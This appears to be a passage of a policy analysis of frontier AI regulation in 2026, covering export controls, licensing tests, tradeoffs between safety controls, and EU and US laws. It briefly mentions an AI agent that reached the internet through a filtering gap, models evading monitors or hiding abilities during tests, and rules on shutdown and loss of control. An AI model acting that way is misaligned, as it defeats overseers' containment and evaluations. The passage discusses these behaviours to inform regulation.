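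The restrictions did not last long. On the day of OpenAI's preview, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, he withdrew it for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* explains that Anthropic had added more safeguards. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

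Concern about misuse drove all of this. The classified test measures hacking ability, the export letter was about foreign spies, and the dispute with Anthropic was over a jailbreak. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It does not mention misalignment or loss of control.

### Voluntary or not?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only, because developers who had seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight could hardly treat a government request as optional. Conner objects mainly that the president took this power in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. He says a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before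 an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a company whose competitor the president's family had invested in. Conner does not allege that either has happened.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. But he wants Congress to write the rules, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

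The administration presents the order as cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. In the order, the administration promises to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities defend themselves, and blames its predecessor for burdening developers with bureaucracy. For the export controls, the Commerce Department relied on existing powers over technologies essential to national security and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern. The government could also point out that it acted within days, which Congress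 could not have done.

In June the system worked like a licence, since one company lost its market and another waited for clearance. But two cases are weak evidence that the system is permanent, and a developer that refused a request wouldn't break any law unless the Commerce Department sent it a letter too. The uncertainty is itself a problem, because a developer can't design a model to meet a standard that nobody has published.

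Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, developers keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log who uses it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September added that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. One source summed up the framework's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

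The framework leaves a large gap even against misuse because it excludes open-weight models, and attackers can wait a few months for one of similar ability. It does less about misalignment. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, so a developer may have used a model internally for months before the review. The limits on employees' access could help contain a misaligned model, but only during the review.

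Congress may replace this arrangement. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Other bills, including the FRONTIER Act, would also regulate the most advanced models, but Congress has not passed any of them.

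### How much an approval test achieves

Any of these systems is only as good as its tests. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous and 95 are safe. If the test wrongly fails 10% of the safe models, 85.5 safe models pass on average.

| | Test catches 90% of dangerous models | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models approved | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe models approved | 85.5 | 85.5 |
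| Share of approved models that are dangerous | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Safe models blocked for each dangerous one blocked | 2.1 | 6.3 |

With no test, 5% of the models on sale would be dangerous. The better test removes almost all of that danger, and the worse one removes about a fifth of it. A test for misuse may come close to the better one, because testers can ask a model to carry out the dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. A test for misalignment may be more like the worse one, because a misaligned model may behave well during testing.

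The weak test blocks about six safe models for each dangerous one, so it is still worth having if releasing a dangerous model harms society more than about six times as much as blocking a safe one. That is easily true if the dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

A licence that covers all three sources would need at least three tests, and each added test could wrongly fail more safe models. If each test wrongly fails 10% of safe models, independently of the others, only 73% pass all three. About 26 of the 95 safe models would fail at least one test, compared with 9.5 under a single test. Developers could appeal or try again, but each attempt would take time.

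Anthropic argued in June that no developer can yet make a model resist every jailbreak, so a government that made this the pass mark for everyone would essentially halt new releases. If that is right, every model would fail, and the test could not identify the dangerous ones. A better test would measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible and how much effort it takes.

### Approval, testing and liability together

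Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also examined approval and testing in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their economic model, developers and officials are uncertain how much harm an algorithm will do to people who are not its customers. They found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best outcome for society. When tests are cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to that outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

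A hypothetical case shows one reason why approval needs support from liability. A model would bring $100 million of benefits but have a 5% chance of doing $1 billion of harm to outsiders. Officials who compare benefits with harm would approve it, because the expected harm is $50 million. A $5 million safeguard would reduce the chance of harm to 1%, saving outsiders $40 million on average. But a developer that already has approval and owes no damages has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

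Even incomplete liability can change this decision. If the developer could pay at most $300 million in damages, the $5 million safeguard would reduce its expected damages from $15 million to $3 million, so it would be worth buying. If the developer could pay only $100 million, the safeguard would reduce its expected damages by just $4 million, and the developer would not buy it unless officials required it.

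Guerreiro and colleagues' result fits ordinary accidents best, because a system with one job is fairly cheap to test. Good tests for misalignment are not yet available and would not be cheap. The combination would still make developers more careful, but we have no reason to expect it to come close to the ideal.

### Incumbents, politics and missing measures

Critics of licensing have long warned that it protects the leading companies. The conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity made this case in 2023 in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, after OpenAI's chief executive appeared before a Senate committee that was discussing licences. The group argued that OpenAI could easily afford to comply, while a start-up might stay small to avoid needing a licence.

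The secrecy of the 2026 framework strengthens this objection. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Open-source developers, however, were largely absent from the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

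A high threshold protects most small companies, because few of them train models with 10²⁶ operations. But Khan points out that a start-up would still have to pay for approval when it tries to join the leaders. If approval cost a hypothetical $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. The government could remove most of this disadvantage by paying for the tests and publishing the criteria, so the objection is a good argument against a badly designed licence, but not against licensing.

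Political abuse is harder to prevent through design, and people on both sides of American politics fear it. Americans for Prosperity worried that officials would use licences to control what chatbots tell people, and that a conservative search engine might not get one. Conner has similar fears about a Republican president. The June episode has already raised similar suspicions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

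The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar danger in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it held that a state board that approved films before release had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a court. Congress could write the same protections into an AI licence whether or not courts treat a model's output as speech. Anthropic has asked for something close to this, a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

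If officials have to decide quickly, the law has to specify what happens if they miss the deadline. Under OpenAI's plan, the release goes ahead, which prevents politicians from blocking a company by doing nothing. But an agency with too few staff would then approve models by default. A better rule would let officials ask a court for more time if they can point to a specific danger.

The lack of agreed measures is the most serious of these objections for misalignment. Khan observes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, although OpenAI's plan would require tests for both. If Congress overrode state laws before federal tests were ready, neither system would work in the meantime.

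However, a licence could depend on test attacks against the developer's containment and on timed shutdown drills, rather than on measuring a model's goals. Officials could require both today. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead collect test results first and use them to design permanent standards. That is a sensible way to develop the missing measures, but in the meantime officials would have no power to refuse a model that failed.

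## Where does a control against one risk worsen another?

A licence can set conditions against misuse, accidents and misalignment, but these conditions may conflict. A rule that prevents accidents can give attackers useful information, and a barrier against attackers can also keep out people who would have stopped a disaster. Regulators of chemical plants, airliners and nuclear reactors dealt with such conflicts before AI developers did.

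### Chemical plants, cockpit doors and reactors

US law required more than 15,000 sites that handled very dangerous chemicals to describe what an accident could do to the surrounding area. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to publish these scenarios online, expecting neighbours and local officials to press the sites to become safer. The FBI objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a target. The EPA left the scenarios off its website, but people could still request them under freedom-of-information law. Congress blocked those requests for at least a year with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The act also gave the president a year to assess the dangers of accidents and attacks and write a permanent rule.

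In their rule *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the EPA and the Department of Justice found that publishing the accident scenarios would probably make accidents fewer and less severe, but that putting them online would help terrorists choose targets. The evidence on accidents came from a public register of toxic emissions. Plants that the press had named as bad polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than other plants did. Critics credited the cuts to economic incentives and other regulations. The agencies did not try to quantify either risk.

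Their compromise lets anyone read the scenarios for up to 10 sites a month, on paper, in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Readers may take notes but not make copies. At that rate, one person would need 125 years to read about all 15,000 sites, but a resident can read about a nearby plant in an afternoon. An online tool also tells people whether an accident could affect their address. The Congressional Research Service (2006) later noted that restricting information may be the cheapest way to reduce the risk of terrorism, but that it makes plant owners less accountable.

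In aviation, a barrier meant to keep attackers out of the cockpit also protected a pilot who deliberately crashed his aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators around the world required reinforced cockpit doors. On Germanwings aircraft, crew members outside could enter an emergency code that opened the door after 15 seconds, but anyone inside could override it. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked until the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

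France's air accident investigators, the BEA, concluded that regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," they wrote. The investigators considered fingerprint readers, a key for the pilot who leaves, and a door placed behind the lavatory. They recommended none of these, because each would either weaken protection against hijackers, whom they judged the greater danger, or add cost with little or no gain in security. The European regulator had already advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this would make suicide by a pilot harder, but warned that letting another person into the cockpit could create a new security risk.

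Nuclear regulators deliberately look for such conflicts. They use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. Slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) include an example of a measure that serves both aims and one that sets them in conflict. A reactor's containment building keeps radiation in and attackers out, but barriers that delay intruders can also delay staff who need to reach a fault or escape.

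*A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, an IAEA report from two expert groups that advise the agency, recommends that governments consider safety and security together when they write laws. Where separate authorities oversee the two, they should have a formal way to cooperate, and their experts should train one another. Security staff already use accident analysis to identify the equipment whose sabotage would do the most damage. The groups also suggest publishing general principles and experience while keeping the details of protective systems confidential. AI regulators could similarly check how each proposed control on misuse would affect accidents and misalignment, and how controls on those risks would affect misuse.

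### Obedience helps whoever gives the orders

Training a model to follow instructions reduces misalignment, but it also makes the model more useful to a malicious user. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this conflict for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. An AGI with unintended goals might seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. Developers try to prevent this by aligning the system with human goals. But an AGI that does whatever its operators want could give them enough power to dominate everyone else.

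A malicious operator needs a system that reliably follows instructions. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and a system carries out each step as instructed 80% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds only about 11% of the time. If better alignment raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the attack succeeds about 90% of the time. Developers want this improvement because it makes lawful projects more reliable in the same way.

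Some philosophers have treated alignment as conflicting by definition with preventing misuse, since an aligned system does what its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because a developer could align a system with a much wider group than its operators. If the system's goals took account of everyone whose interests matter, there would be no one outside that group for it to harm on the operator's behalf. Korinek and Balwit's "social alignment" is a similar idea.

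Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a long criminal plan. But partial alignment could also leave both risks high, if it did little to prevent a takeover but allowed a single catastrophic act of misuse. A system's goals could match its operators' wishes only at one time, or keep following those wishes as they change. Fixed goals are harder for an operator to misuse later, but they may stop matching what people want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest giving systems limited goals, such as finishing one task, because these provide less reason to accumulate power.

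They think the conflict is likely in practice, because the main training methods work for almost any purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Someone with different preferences can use the same method to make a model help with crime. The developers of constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human judgements with a model's own, acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Users who can only send requests have to trick a model into misbehaving, but its designers, or anyone who steals it, can retrain it.

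This argument is more convincing for designers and thieves than for ordinary users, because a developer can train a model to help with most requests and refuse harmful ones. Refusals often fail today, but research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile requests, could make them more reliable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct way for such research to increase misuse, though they warn that a perfectly robust model would be hard to redirect if its goals were wrong from the start. They describe their conclusions as speculative and based on only a few techniques.

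A partial solution is for a model to always accept an authorised order to stop but refuse harmful orders to act. An attacker would seldom gain much by stopping the model, unless it was protecting something. Retraining is harder to handle, because developers need it to correct a misaligned model but criminals can also use it to corrupt a safe one. A developer could require two people to approve any change to a model's safeguards, which would make abuse by one insider harder but not impossible.

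### Secret weights keep out researchers as well as thieves

Keeping a model's weights secret makes misuse harder, but it also makes accidental faults and unintended goals harder for outside researchers to find. Some methods examine or alter a model's internal activity, and researchers can't use them if they can only send the model prompts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that open weights particularly help independent researchers with little money.

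Secrecy also concentrates power. It protects the public from outsiders who would misuse a model, but leaves everyone more dependent on the few people who control it, and offers no protection if one of them misuses it. It doesn't reliably keep outsiders out either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to severe breaches at Google, Microsoft, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), all of which spend heavily on security.

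Vetted access can serve both aims if researchers study the model on the developer's computers and take away only their results. This resembles the chemical reading rooms, where people may take notes but not copies. Each extra copy of the model adds to the chance of a leak. If 100 researchers each held a copy, and each had a hypothetical one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, there would be almost a 10% chance of at least one leak that year. Keeping the model on the developer's computers avoids this risk, although a researcher could still help someone else break in.

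OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that outsiders can learn about a model's risks without holding its weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the companies tested each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse. The exchange therefore produced evidence on both misalignment and misuse. But companies that give each other access voluntarily can also withdraw it. It would be better for a public body to decide who qualifies for access, because a developer could exclude its critics.

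### Warnings that also inform attackers

Publishing what went wrong helps other developers prevent accidents and misalignment, but it can also help attackers. When OpenAI disclosed that an agent had reached the internet through a gap in the company's filtering of website names, other companies learned where to look for the same gap, and so did anyone hoping to exploit it. Public reports can also become training data, so a detailed account of how an agent avoided a monitor might teach later models to do the same.

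AI developers faced a similar choice in 2026 over weaknesses that their models found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was almost ideal. The world is moving to "post-quantum" methods, which should withstand future quantum computers, and public attempts to break them can show which ones to trust.

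By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies found them separately while testing unreleased models and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), and have restricted access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

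*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government, which also wanted secrecy, asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries.

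The companies were right to withhold the methods for now, because defenders don't need them. A bank can move to the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones. Many other warnings are harder to give without sharing dangerous details. A published fix for ordinary software can reveal the flaw it repairs, and a developer may need the details of a rival's incident to find the same fault in its own systems.

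Secrecy still has drawbacks, even in this case. Independent cryptographers can't do the kind of checking that Green welcomed in July, so they can't confirm that the replacements are free of the same weaknesses. The public also can't tell whether officials are using their influence well. VandeHei reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

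Confidential reporting with a deadline would reduce this conflict. A developer would send the full account to a public authority at once, and the authority would pass the technical details to companies with the same weakness. The public would get a general warning immediately and a fuller account once the repair was in place, or on a fixed date unless officials could justify a longer delay. The 1999 chemical law similarly imposed secrecy first but required a public rule within a year. The authority would also need good security, since its records of unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to thieves.

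### Some tests need the safeguards off

A test for dangerous abilities can mislead if the model's safeguards stay on. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, the public version never succeeded, but the same model often did without its safeguards. Anyone who saw only the public version's results might have concluded that an attacker would gain little by stealing the model.

Turning off a model's safeguards for a test gives a regulator better evidence about misuse but makes the test more dangerous. A model that is misaligned, or that merely misunderstands its task, has fewer restrictions if it escapes the test environment. OpenAI had weakened safeguards in this way before the July break-in. A successful test can also produce results worth stealing, such as the cryptography findings.

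Developers nevertheless have good reasons to run these tests. In the joint statement, they say they test cryptographic abilities to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act. Test results can also help developers decide who gets access to a model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to limit its Astra model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, after judging that the model had reached a "critical" level of risk in that area.

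Most of the conflict disappears if developers switch off only the safeguards that would distort the result. A test of hacking ability requires a model that doesn't refuse to hack, but the test can run offline, with full monitoring and a working shutdown system. A regulator could therefore let developers remove refusals only after they strengthen containment. Some conflict would remain, because a realistic test may need a large network, and a larger network gives the model more possible ways to escape.

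### Controls that help against all three

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a measure a "uniform improvement" if it reduces the risk of either misuse or an AI takeover without increasing the other. Their candidates include less competition between developers, outside risk assessments, clearer liability, compulsory safety cases and checks on customers' identities. They think governance measures meet this standard more often than technical ones do, and so deserve more weight. But the standard is low, because a measure needs to reduce only one of the two risks. Identity checks meet it by reducing misuse without harming alignment.

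Fewer measures make a real contribution against misuse, accidents and misalignment alike. The ratings below are judgements.

| Control | Misuse | Accidents | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Strong against thieves until a similar open-weight model appears; weak against insiders | Slight: fewer copies in careless hands | Moderate: harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
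| Confidential incident reports | Moderate: companies learn of new methods of attack | Strong: others can repair the same fault | Moderate: works only if someone notices the behaviour |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Moderate: mainly against insiders and lax checks on customers | Moderate: exposes known faults and skipped tests | Moderate to strong: staff may be the only witnesses to internal tests |
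| Less competitive pressure | Moderate: more time to build safeguards and defences | Moderate: more time for testing | Strong if developers use the time for alignment research |

Securing model weights should come first, because several other controls, including refusals and shutdown systems, depend on it. But security staff should not use secrecy to keep inspectors out.

Reporting can conflict with liability. A company that describes its mistakes in detail gives plaintiffs evidence against it, so it may write less or investigate less closely. American law deals with this in aviation by barring official accident investigators' reports from lawsuits for damages, though victims can still prove the same facts in other ways. AI incident reports could have similar protection, with penalties for companies that fail to file them.

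The Germanwings crash shows a risk of relying on people to speak up. A doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot two weeks before the crash, but none of the doctors who treated him told the authorities. German law allowed them to break confidentiality to avert an "imminent danger" but did not define the term, and a doctor who wrongly disclosed a patient's secrets could go to prison for up to a year. The co-pilot also had reasons to hide his illness, since he would have lost his income and career. The BEA, which investigated the crash, contrasts this with the French nuclear industry, where an employee who becomes unfit for a job can move to another at the same salary.

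An AI company's employees may face similar pressures if they have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares that would fall in value after a scandal. A law to protect them should therefore specify which dangers they may report, shield them from lawsuits and dismissal, and compensate them if they lose their jobs anyway. It should also give them a secure way to reach officials who can handle dangerous technical details. Without one, an employee who discovers that a model can break widely used encryption has to choose between staying silent and telling a journalist.

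## Which kind of risk were the existing laws drafted for?

The EU's AI Act began as a law about accidents. American rules for frontier models began mainly with misuse, and since 2025 state legislators have also covered loss of control. The scope of these laws matters because a regulator can weigh one danger against another only if it has legal power over both. The definitions need the closest reading because they determine when a company has to act.

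### The EU began with products

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions and sales material. Screening job applicants was a high-risk purpose, so the provider of a program for it would have had to meet product-safety duties, which deal mostly with accidents. The draft also banned a few deliberate practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It had no category for a system that pursues a goal of its own.

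The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 exposed a gap, because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Legislators then added duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". One of the final act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, lists all three sources of risk, namely major accidents, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The duties are short and general. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

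Companies that sign the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are mainly misuse, while loss of control covers misalignment. Accidents are not on the list, but incident reporting covers them, because a company has to report a death or a serious disruption of infrastructure whatever caused it.

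The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and the AI Office can also apply them to individual smaller models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites Epoch AI estimates from May 2026 of three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more above 10²⁵. The EU threshold therefore covered about six times as many models as the American one. Both counts are probably too low, since developers seldom publish how much computing they used.

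### American rules began with weapons

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It gave three examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first two are examples of misuse and the third of misalignment. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS notes that most state bills still use the order's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

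California's SB 1047 tried to go further in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly described its target as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Its list of "critical harms" included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and weapons that cause mass casualties. The list also included serious damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

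Developers would have needed the means to shut a model down completely, and companies renting out computing clusters would have had to check their customers. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that covering only the largest models might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones.

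A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

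- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is misuse, and evading control is usually misalignment. The clause on unsupervised crime could cover either. The law also excludes information already publicly available in a similar form, which serves as a rough test of uplift.

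SB 53 separately requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Only deception must be reported even if it causes no injury or damage, although deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. The incident rules therefore cover misalignment at least as much as misuse. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

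New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came to resemble California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, but negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment brought the act closer to SB 53 and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The amendment also added loss of control to the risks the act covers.

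Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. Unlike California's law, it requires independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

### Most large accidents fall outside the state definitions

Suppose a frontier model running a power grid overloads a transmission line, as in the DeepMind paper's example, and the blackout kills 60 people. The death toll meets SB 53's threshold, but the model has not helped with a weapon, launched a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control. SB 53 also covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but those crimes require a guilty state of mind, and the overload was a mistake. The risk of such a blackout is therefore not a "catastrophic risk", and the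 developer's safety framework need not address it.

The developer might still have to report the blackout as a loss of control that caused death. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a court would have to decide whether the phrase includes a system that simply made a bad decision.

The legislature's findings mention dangers from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". But the definition mostly covers malfunctions in which a model attacks someone or escapes control. SB 1047 would have covered more accidents, because its clause on unsupervised crime included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. The narrower wording is defensible where another regulator is responsible, as with power grids. However, an energy regulator supervises the power company and may have no authority over the company that trained the model.

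### Two federal bills

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two very different bills on 23 July 2026. One of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, copies most of the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the clause on weapons. This fills a gap in SB 53, whose clause on unsupervised attacks does not apply if a criminal uses a model to write malicious software but directs the cyberattack personally, because the attack then has human oversight. The federal clause would cover such an attack if the damage could be large enough.

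The bill would also expand incident reporting by requiring developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It has three tiers of duties. Every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports on its models. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Licensed private organisations would continuously assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

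In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

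The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is mainly about misalignment. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as a system pursuing "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", which is close to how researchers define misalignment. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate had defined "loss-of-control scenario" a year earlier.

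Loss of control is one of four kinds of incident that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The others are a system interfering with an order to shut it down, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage (a tenth of California's threshold). The blackout in the example would count as unintended conduct, so this bill covers large accidents that SB 53 leaves out.

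The bill's definition of loss of control may be broader than its drafters meant. It covers a model pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, and the bill distinguishes a system's operator from its users. If a customer tricked a model into planning a robbery, that misuse would count as loss of control under a literal reading. Adding "or user" to the definition would fix this.

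The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let officials act before any harm occurred, but only against a threatened catastrophe. Under the Kill Switch Act, they could respond to much smaller incidents, but only after one had happened outside structured testing. A developer that defied an order for 30 days could owe up to $300 million for a single violation of the FRONTIER Act and up to $600 million under the Kill Switch Act.

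Neither bill has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws where they protect people better, but had not published the new text a week later.

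| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who has duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | In force; the Commission can fine companies since August 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office names | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Executive Order 14110 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Mainly developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | None of its own |
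| SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing; computing clusters; auditors | 30% of the cost of training computing |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California | $3 million for repeat violations |
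| SB 315 | Legislators passed it in May 2026; the FRONTIER Act's sponsors listed it among state statutes in July | As in California, plus auditors | $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House, with a revision pending | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | $10 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Companies offering systems that took over $100 million of computing, with $500 million in revenue from them | $20 million a day |

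### How to classify a crime that nobody supervised

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. The state bills were SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and two that have not passed, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. All six cover weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with little human control. SB 53 was the first to list loss of control as a catastrophic risk, and the Massachusetts, Illinois and New York bills then did the same.

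SB 1047 did not list loss of control as a separate harm, but its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested. The later SB 53 went further by requiring developers to plan in advance for the danger of a model evading control.

Whether these bills are mainly about misuse depends on how one classifies unsupervised crime. All six cover weapons as well as unsupervised attacks and crimes, and four also cover loss of control. If each category counts once per bill, treating unsupervised crime as misuse gives 12 entries for misuse and 4 for misalignment, while treating it as misalignment gives 6 for misuse and 10 for misalignment.

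The count is only a rough guide, because a passing mention counts as much as a central provision. The six bills also weren't drafted independently. CSIS thinks SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards its wording once California had settled on it.

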